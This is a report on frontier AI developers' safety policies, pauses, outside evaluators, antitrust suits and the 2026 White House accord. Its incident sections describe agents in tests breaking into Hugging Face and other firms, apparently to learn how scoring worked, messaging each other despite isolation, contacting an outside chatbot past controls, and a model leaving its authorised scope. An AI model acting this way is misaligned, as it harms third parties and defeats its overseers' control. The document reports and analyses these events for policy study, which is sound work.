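Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, defining AI Safety Levels and the safeguards that models at each level of capability would need. As quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling outpaces the company's ability to follow its safety procedures. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), this requirement had become "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

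Anthropic could always get out of the promise by amending the policy. A footnote in the 2024 version also allowed it to lower its requirements if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. An Anthropic employee points to such language in the forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, but concedes that readers could easily have thought the company was "binding ourselves to the mast". In the comments on the LessWrong copy of the post, one critic replied that Anthropic staff had told them more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company in this way.

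### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. It now separates what the company plans to do regardless of competitors from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone. A duty to delay development remains only in an appendix about competitors. The table summarises that appendix in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July and was still current in mid-November.

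| Situation | What Anthropic must do |
|---|---|
| It has, or will imminently have, a "highly capable" model, and there is "clear evidence" that no competitor soon will | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is "strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
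| A competitor adopts a clearly better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| Rivals are close, and at least one is careless or nobody can tell | No required delay |

The appendix has no entry for the situation in the last row, which is the most likely one. Anthropic must delay only if it has good evidence about its rivals, so without that evidence it is free to continue. Under version 2.0, by contrast, the company had to make a positive case that its models were well short of the danger thresholds. If Anthropic has a duty to delay because it is ahead, that duty also ends when a rival catches up, even if the risk that justified the delay remains.

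Anthropic remains free to pause in any situation, and says it would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. If it judges industry-wide risk to be high but carries on partly because its own models add little to that risk, it must publish a comparison with its competitors and describe what it has done to warn the public. Both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, must then approve the decision to continue. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's share prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust, so this check may be weaker than it looks.

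### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic calls this a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, it argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. One executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Semafor adds that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation.

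The company gave its rivals as the reason for weakening its promise. In the case of AlphaGo, nobody in authority is on record as giving the rival's result as the reason for a decision. The company also wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it weakened its promise because it expected rivals to be careless, before any had been. Cooperation in a stag hunt fails the same way, when players stop cooperating because they expect others to stop.

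Anthropic's weaker promise doesn't necessarily mean less safety effort. The same rewrite that removed a promise to stop also committed the company to publish a risk report every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals against which it grades itself.

Critics think that was a bad exchange. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and he asks, "If Anthropic can't make the commitment, why should anyone else?" His question matters most for later agreements, because a company that has withdrawn one promise will find it harder to convince rivals that it will keep another.

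The timing adds to the suspicion. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) said on its page *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had crossed one of its thresholds for automating AI research. Two weeks later it replaced the policy. But crossing that threshold required the company to make a written case that it had dealt with the risk of misaligned models, not to pause, and a comprehensive rewrite probably took longer than two weeks. Anthropic can also argue that an honest conditional promise is better than an absolute one that it would amend under pressure.

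### The threshold in November 2026

A "highly capable" model is one that crosses the policy's threshold for automated AI research. The threshold is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate, plausibly because of automation.

On 10 November Anthropic amended its share prospectus to say that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that a day earlier the company had said its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Both statements can be true, because the earlier one was only about that model.

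Crossing the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. It plans to log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for threats, test its models' alignment systematically, run ambitious security projects, and publish the results with outside review. It must delay only if there is also either clear evidence that no competitor is about to reach the threshold, or strong evidence that every competitor at or near it has contained the risk. OpenAI's steadily rising success rates for its research agents make a clear lead hard to show, and its agents' break-in at Hugging Face makes it hard to argue that every rival has contained the risk. Anthropic did postpone training its next model by at least six weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, but it presented the delay as voluntary.

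Anthropic also decides for itself whether it has crossed the threshold. In August it put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, which saw the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's own figures, according to Zinner. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at both organisations, leaned towards thinking that they had not.

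Anthropic had revised the definition on 8 July, a week before the date that the August report covers. Under the new wording, the threshold isn't met if AI tools are only making up for a slowdown from other causes. The change is reasonable because the threshold is meant to detect progress that speeds up further progress. The company's announcement in November also counts against the idea that it revised the definition to avoid meeting the threshold. However, admitting that the threshold has been crossed is much easier now that doing so no longer forces a halt.

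### What other developers have written

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work) before OpenAI did. It worried that the last stage of development could become a race without time for precautions. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

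OpenAI's commitment to assist a rival that shares its values would end a race by merging two of the teams, as Armstrong and colleagues recommend. But OpenAI decides whether a rival shares its values, and it has a commercial reason to find that none does. It has never publicly named a rival that meets the conditions.

Later clauses deal with careless rivals instead. The table gives the wording's effect in the versions of 2025.

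| Policy | When a rival's conduct matters | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may lower its own requirements, but must confirm the change in risk, announce the adjustment, judge that it adds little risk, and stay more protective than the rival |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (February 2025) | Other developers don't adopt similar protocols | Google's own adoption may depend on theirs |
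| Meta's Frontier AI Framework (February 2025) | Other models or tools already make the same harm possible | Meta promises to stop development only if its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe and it can't reduce the risk |

OpenAI's clause is the hardest to use quietly, because the company has to announce the change. Meta's needs no announcement, because a model that helps people build a weapon no longer uniquely enables that harm once a competitor has released one with the same ability. Anthropic doesn't need to invoke a clause, because its policy requires a delay only when rivals are far behind or known to be careful.

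### What developers did

How developers test and report on their models is better evidence than their policies, which can change without any change in the work. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers days to check new models, compared with months previously. The report drew on interviews with eight people familiar with the tests, some of whom blamed competition. One person who had tested GPT-4 said some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. Because these accounts are recollections rather than logs, they support the claim that testing got shorter but not a precise figure for how much.

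Anyone can check whether a safety document was late by comparing its date with the model's release date. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 and published the first model card for it, a summary of the model's tests and limits, about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its card in August. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. Customers could therefore use Gemini and Grok before outsiders could read about their safety, but this doesn't show that the companies had skipped the tests.

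In 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline and had omitted some basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do. It said the extra days had allowed better tests, then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. Although the delay was trivial, the company responded by relaxing the rule it had missed, and it needed no outside approval to do so.

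The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter limits on AI, asked a panel of outside experts to grade seven developers in July 2025. Anthropic got the highest mark, a C+. The panel worked from public documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire, so the grades partly measure how much a company discloses. All seven developers face competition, so comparing their grades can't isolate its effect.

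Competition can also raise safety effort. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real" but describes how competition for recruits can counteract it. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then often take more interest in the practice. This is his account of his own company, but the mechanism is plausible because a small number of researchers are very valuable to all the developers.

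Anthropic's record is mixed in the same way. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz relays an exchange between Amodei and the critic Nathan Calvin. Calvin's complaints include the new scaling policy, heavy spending on speeding up AI research, and a separate compliance framework with no binding rules on models used inside the company. Amodei replies by citing strict filters against biological misuse, the delayed release of Claude Mythos, and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz accepts that these decisions cost the company a great deal, so anyone who claims that competition always defeats caution has to explain them.

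### Explanations other than rivalry

A shorter testing period does not necessarily mean less testing. OpenAI told the Financial Times that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient, and Anthropic's experience makes this plausible. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), Anthropic aimed to develop an internal method that would find jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding flaws. It declared that it had met the goal in October 2026, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with bounties run between April and September. Anthropic assessed its own results, and the comparison covered only the filters against biological weapons. The result is still a good reason not to use hours of human testing to compare safety effort across several years.

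But automated tests don't help with harmful behaviour that nobody thought to look for, and automation doesn't explain why a model card comes out weeks after the model.

Developers also change their minds about what is dangerous. In 2024 Anthropic decided that its original threshold for a model's ability to copy itself and operate on its own didn't call for stronger safeguards after all. In May 2025 it removed sophisticated insiders from the attackers its ASL-3 security standard had to stop, arguing that the main danger at that level was many users bypassing a model's safeguards rather than employees stealing the model. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it held to that standard. The argument may be right, but a company under commercial pressure is likely to look harder for reasons to relax a standard than for reasons to delay a release.

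The clearest evidence that rivalry affects safety commitments is in the policies themselves, where companies cite it as a reason. The evidence that it shortened tests comes mostly from anonymous testers.

### How one defection spreads

Conditional promises have a sound purpose, as an example with invented numbers shows. Three developers, A, B and C, each decide whether to test their models carefully. Each developer that does so loses 3 in business but lowers the risk of a shared disaster, and that lower risk is worth 2 to each of the three.

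| Who is careful | A gets | B gets | C gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Only A | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If A promises to be careful whatever its rivals do, it can end up with −1 while B and C benefit from its caution. A can protect itself by promising to be careful only if both rivals are. Such promises can also deter rivals from cutting their tests. Suppose A and B both make one. C would get 4 instead of 3 by cutting its tests while A and B kept theirs, but it would end up with 0 if they responded by cutting theirs too. As long as C expects them to notice quickly, it does better to stay careful.

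C may cut its tests anyway, because it is short of money or thinks the danger is imaginary. If so, it doesn't care whether its rivals are careful, and their threat to stop won't deter it. Suppose B stays careful only if both rivals do, while A needs only one careful rival. When C cuts its tests, B stops being careful. A would have tolerated C's cut alone, but now neither rival is careful, so A stops too. All three fall from 3 to 0, although A and B would still have had 1 each if B had also needed only one careful rival.

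Patience also has a drawback, because if A and B will both tolerate one careless rival, C can cut its tests and keep its payoff of 4 indefinitely. A strict promise deters rivals who care about the danger from defecting, while a patient one limits the damage from defectors who don't care. A developer rarely knows which kind of rival it faces.

OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the careless rival slows the decline in safety standards but doesn't stop it. If developer C cuts its testing from twelve weeks to two, developer B could cut its own to three under this rule.

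Mistakes about rivals can start the same collapse. If B has two careful rivals and independently misjudges each as careless 10% of the time, it will wrongly conclude 19% of the time that at least one has defected. The risk is higher under a rule like Anthropic's, which requires the company to match its rivals' care only if it has strong evidence that they are careful. Outside evaluators could therefore strengthen such promises more than stricter wording would, by giving each developer evidence it can trust about the others.

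The paper *Coordinated Pausing* describes a scheme in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses the relevant work, and other developers pause related work when they hear of it. They resume only after meeting agreed safety thresholds. In its simplest version, the scheme is voluntary and relies on public pressure. It is weakest at the first step, because a developer that reports a failed test has to stop its own work and tell its rivals what its model can do.

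## The developers' attempt to slow down together, July–December 2026

Developers have reasons to keep quiet about failed safety tests, but this became much harder in the summer of 2026, when several tests went wrong and reached other organisations' computers. By mid-September, the heads of four rival developers had publicly backed a call to slow down, and some customers had sued the companies over their support.

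### Break-ins during tests

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for AI developers, although nobody had asked them to. METR reported in August that OpenAI had meant to isolate about 1,200 agents from each other, but they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible.

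Other developers reported similar incidents. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and said on 30 July that Claude had broken into three organisations, which it didn't name. Meta said on 5 August that its Muse model had broken into a company during a test. Google disclosed on 18 September that Gemini had got into three companies in May, but only after the Wall Street Journal asked about it, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

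Four competing developers made similar mistakes, so the problem went beyond one unusually careless company, but this doesn't show that competition caused the mistakes. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, blames haste at OpenAI, which the state sued in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that he cites 80 incidents and a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". These are a plaintiff's allegations, but the lawsuit might reveal internal records that would test them.

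### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped

OpenAI said on 18 August that it had paused some of its training for two weeks. Its post *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August. On 31 August, Anthropic announced its own restrictions in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training contacted an outside chatbot despite controls meant to prevent this. OpenAI stopped that run and then began a much wider pause, according to the Press Trust of India. The Associated Press instead linked the wider pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents probed US government websites.

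| Company and date | What it stopped | For how long | Outside the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks | Training for other purposes, except the largest planned run |
| Anthropic, announced 31 August | External cybersecurity evaluations and the riskier simulated tasks used in training | Several weeks | Other training |
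| OpenAI, announced by 25 September | Training, evaluation and use of its most capable models with tools | Until OpenAI is confident that it has added enough safeguards | Less capable models |
| OpenAI, reported 28 September | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Past the planned date | GPT-6 Astra, which it had already released |

The September pause was the broadest, but its scope is unclear. OpenAI said it would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for those models. If "with tool-use" describes only inference (running a trained model), the pause covered all other training, but if it describes the whole list, training without tools could continue. Most newspapers reported a halt to training, but nobody outside the company could verify it.

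The shelved release is easier to verify than a pause in training, and its cost was more obvious, because customers could see that they didn't have the product. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that GPT-6.1 Astra had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. A pause in training is not publicly visible in the same way, and its cost is hard to estimate from outside because the company still owns the chips and can use them for something else.

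### The letter, the essay and the replies

Before the July break-in, Anthropic had suggested a coordinated, verified pause. Nicholas Felstead discussed the suggestion on 29 June in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026). In July, employees of several rival developers signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", warning that companies might be close to automating AI research and that competition kept any of them from slowing down alone.

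More than 1,100 people signed the letter, according to The AI Daily Brief. The signers included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for pacing, but didn't promise to slow down themselves. Their signatures are weak evidence that an agreement would hold. In both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, players prefer joint restraint to joint racing, so even someone who would break an agreement has reason to ask for one.

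On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further. He gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults as the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet's computing and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His plan had three steps:

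1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each developer gives outside experts continuing, employee-like access to check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei said parts of this would need legal help from governments.
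3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify them.

Only the first step included any commitments, and "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Amodei thought calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because the models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He compared studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* lists how he wants to use the time, including work on alignment, better testing, and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model).

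Sam Altman agreed the same day that developers needed to pace frontier development and said OpenAI would also adopt embedded evaluators. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support too. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI makes the Grok models, wrote "Dario is right", but later added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities would do little about Amodei's first worry, because a company could still use an unreleased model to help build its successor.

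On 15 September, Mark Zuckerberg suggested that the industry didn't need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had already delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation outright.

### What became of the embedded evaluators

Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR staff had company computers, office space and internal access roughly equal to those of its own risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged material and the design of its models remained off limits. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes but can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing the contents, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar sus propios* (2026).

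These terms followed a dispute over what outside reviewers could publish. Reuters had reported that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over it. Anthropic then became more flexible, according to a person familiar with the talks. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic's other evaluators have fewer rights. For example, SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

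OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, which it announced on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Evaluator at OpenAI | Arrangement | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months | Find out whether models try to undermine human control and whether OpenAI would notice |
| Transluce | On site for six weeks | Review OpenAI's own alignment tests |
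| METR | Two planned assessments | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far and test its monitoring |
| Goodfire | Researchers working with OpenAI's staff | Analyse the inside of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI improve them |

The evaluators receive the material that OpenAI considers necessary for each task. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "scoped" access. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

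In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised in September. He notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord, a voluntary agreement from late September, without mentioning Altman's pledge. In his view, Goodfire's part looks more like contract work than oversight. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he concludes that the commitment has "not entirely survived contact with reality" at either company, because both have intellectual property to protect.

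Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside the largest banks. But banks can't choose or dismiss their examiners, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI chose their evaluators. An evaluator that wants to be invited back has some reason to soften its criticism. METR's right to publish without permission reduces this problem, but a government could reduce it further by choosing the evaluators or guaranteeing their access.

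The evaluators' work also doesn't fully match the purpose Amodei gave for it. He called them the key to verifying any promise about pace, but all four assignments at OpenAI are about how models behave and how well the company monitors them. OpenAI could do very well on both while training new models as fast as possible. METR's partly redacted November report on Anthropic came closer to that purpose because it estimated the company's speed.

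### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pre-training is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. Anthropic wanted time to improve its alignment work and better protect its models' parameters from theft. Rojas reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026) that the company was moving more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to projects such as alignment. It also trains sensitive models on isolated computers and has fixed more than 18,000 weaknesses in its internal systems.

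The delay doesn't affect models already on sale. Smaller-scale research also continues and will make up some of the lost time, as Amodei acknowledges in the essay's notes. He may extend the delay if he is dissatisfied with progress on security by January, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

Mint's *Why is Anthropic delaying its next AI model until 2027?* reports that Amodei called six weeks significant because only a few months often separate the leading American developers. If the length of task that models can handle grows tenfold a year, a rival that was level with Anthropic and didn't pause could have models that handle tasks about 30% longer after six weeks, assuming that the whole delay carried through to release. Six weeks is also about a fifth of the seven months by which Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models trailed American ones. The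 disadvantage is noticeable but unlikely to decide a race.

Outsiders have to trust Anthropic about both dates, because they can't see when a pre-training run begins and don't know whether this one would have begun in November. If Anthropic gave METR its training schedule in advance, METR could confirm that a run had moved without revealing anything about the model's design.

Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait after it finishes training each new model. During that time it won't use the model for research that increases capabilities, but can use it for safety and security work. Amodei compares the wait to the control rods that slow a nuclear reaction, and suggests lengthening it over time.

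If developing each new model takes 120 days, a 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by at most 12%, and probably by less, since staff can keep using the previous model. If AI later reduced the 120 days to 28, the same wait could lengthen the cycle by up to 50%. A fixed wait therefore slows development only slightly today, but would slow it more if self-improvement sped up. The exemption for research meant to make a model follow instructions better is the weak point, because such research may also make the model more capable, and Anthropic decides which kind of research it is doing.

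Within hours of Amodei's announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a limit on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Developers would raise the limit in stages as they learned to control each level. UA.News describes the proposal as a plan for future models, with no delay to match Anthropic's. To track progress, OpenAI offered to publish its models' perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that gives each correct next word a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and better models score lower. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that laboratories calculate perplexity differently. Developers would need a common test before they could base a limit on it.

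### Why an agreement to slow down can be illegal

Suppose four companies that each improve their AI model every four months agree to do so every six months instead. Their subscribers would pay the same price for two improvements a year instead of three, and couldn't get the third by switching to a competitor. If only one company slowed down, its subscribers could switch. Under American antitrust law, a company can therefore slow down by itself, but agreeing with its rivals to do so may be illegal.

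Section 1 of the Sherman Act, passed in 1890, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. When competitors plainly agree to limit output, courts generally condemn the agreement without asking whether it was reasonable. For less clear-cut agreements, they weigh the harm to competition against the benefits to competition.

Safety is an awkward defence in either case. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers who had banned competitive bidding argued that competition on price would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court ruled that they couldn't justify the ban by arguing that competition itself was harmful. A developer that says competition makes AI dangerous makes much the same argument.

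On 18 September four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent everyone in the country who pays for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini. They claim that the companies made an unlawful agreement, largely on 12 September, when the leaders of the other three companies publicly supported Amodei's essay. They say the agreement reduces the value of their subscriptions. They also cite the July letter, which acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own, lobbying for regulation or asking for an antitrust exemption, according to AsiaOne's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

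SpaceXAI tried to leave the joint case and send its customers' claims to private arbitration. The plaintiffs opposed this on 27 October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). By 16 November the judge had refused to separate SpaceXAI's part of the case (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). The ruling did not decide whether the companies broke the law, and the class was still only proposed.

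The companies' best defence is probably that they never agreed on anything. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), plaintiffs need facts that suggest an actual agreement, not just similar behaviour by competitors. Nobody who replied to Amodei named a speed, a date or a limit, and Musk expected research to continue at the same pace. OpenAI and Anthropic paused different work at different times and gave their own reasons. However, competitors can form an agreement through public statements, so speaking openly doesn't rule one out.

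The law also protects competitors who jointly petition the government, which covers the July letter's main request. Finally, the subscribers would have to show that they lost something. Anthropic is still selling its current models during its delay, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests.

All these defences weaken as pacing becomes more effective. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms sustain pacing by watching each other's speed and threatening to race after any breach. Cartels enforce production limits in much the same way. Vague public support for slowing down is easy to defend in court but gives rivals little assurance. A precise, monitored limit would reassure them, but it would also give plaintiffs a much stronger case.

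Amodei asked the US government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The waiver's effect would depend on its legal form. The Justice Department can review a plan and state in a letter that it doesn't intend to challenge it, but customers could still sue. Only a statute can protect companies from private lawsuits. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act already provides a defence for companies that follow a voluntary agreement made under government supervision, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency used it for medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026), Felstead argues that policymakers already have the tools to remove the fear of liability.

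There is little political will to use them. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican critic of the large technology companies, said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption, because they could use it to collude. A waiver could address part of his objection by covering test results, incidents and safety thresholds but not prices, customers or ordinary release dates. Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption to begin giving the public more confidence in its safety. He is right about outside evaluators and published tests, which a company can adopt alone, but a shared limit on speed is much riskier without legal protection.

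### How much restraint was it?

OpenAI and Anthropic have each held back while rivals continued, so it is no longer literally true that no developer will do so, as some people say. OpenAI held up its largest planned training run and shelved a finished product. In February, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause because its rivals might not stop, but nine months later it delayed a major run without any assurance that they would. Its policy didn't require the delay, and Amodei said no particular incident had caused it.

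But the pauses don't show that developers would accept a large or lasting disadvantage. OpenAI paused after failures by its own agents, and a company can have commercial reasons to fix a product that breaks into other people's computers. Anthropic's six-week pause is less than an eighth of the extra year that Amodei says could greatly reduce the risk. When Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September, he accused both companies of still racing towards self-improving superintelligence.

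Critics also suspect the leaders' motives. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares. He argues that the industry shouldn't be trusted to police itself. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion on the stock market eleven days before it announced the delay, so it could afford to wait more easily than most developers. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, notes that people have read the September essay as anything from marketing for the share sale to a proposal that falls far short of what is needed.

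The suspicion that a slowdown is meant to protect a lead is much stronger for a joint speed limit than for Anthropic's own delay. If every developer slowed by the same amount, Anthropic and OpenAI would stay ahead, and Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A delay that Anthropic imposes only on itself gives its rivals a chance to catch up, though it may still win the company goodwill with regulators, customers and recruits.

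The evidence that one developer's restraint encourages another's is also mixed. Altman promised embedded evaluators the same day Anthropic did, and two months later OpenAI had four agreements, though on weaker terms than he had promised. There is no similar sign that Anthropic's delay led anyone else to postpone a training run. Meta, which was behind both companies, had already delayed a model when Zuckerberg questioned the need for a joint slowdown. Mentioning that delay helped his case against collective limits, but it still suggests that a trailing developer will sometimes wait, at least when it thinks its own model isn't safe to release.

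## Domestic law as a way to bind every developer

Anthropic's six-week delay gave its rivals time to catch up. If a law had required every American developer to wait as long, their order would have stayed the same. The main argument for legislation is that a developer loses less by being cautious if its competitors have to be equally careful. A law also avoids the problem behind the subscribers' antitrust suit, because companies that separately obey a statute haven't made an agreement with each other.

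### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose two developers, A and B, can each do a month of safety work before releasing a model, or skip it. The table shows their profits in millions of dollars, with A's first.

| No law | B does the work | B skips it |
|---|---|---|
| **A does the work** | 500, 500 | 200, 700 |
| **A skips it** | 700, 200 | 400, 400 |

The developers face the prisoner's dilemma again. Each earns $200 million more by skipping the work, so both skip it and earn $400 million. If a regulator has a 25% chance of catching a developer that skips the work, and fines it $1 billion when it does, skipping costs an average of $250 million, which is more than the developer gains.

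| With the law | B does the work | B skips it |
|---|---|---|
| **A does the work** | 500, 500 | 200, 450 |
| **A skips it** | 450, 200 | 150, 150 |

Each developer now earns 50 more by doing the work, whatever the other does. Nobody pays a fine, and each ends up with 500 instead of 400. The law works as long as

chance of detection × penalty > gain from skipping.

With a 25% chance of detection, the fine must be above $800 million to deter a violation. If auditors raised that chance to 80%, a fine above $250 million would be enough, so inspections can make up for smaller fines. But a developer that expects lasting dominance from being first, or that is about to go bankrupt, may ignore any fine. A regulator that can block the model has a stronger threat against such a company, because it can take away the early release that made breaking the rule worthwhile.

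### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces much of the text. Each company promises to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the results. The monitoring must cover cyber, biological and chemical threats and check whether models break into other systems.

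The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding" (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord doesn't name a common auditor or a single testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*), so two companies could both comply with very different tests.

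In the example above, an outside auditor would raise the chance of detection, but the accord sets no penalty to multiply that chance by. A company that broke its promise would risk embarrassment, and perhaps action by the Federal Trade Commission, which can treat broken public promises as deception. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei welcomed the accord but argued that a single company backing out of voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public. The signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops.

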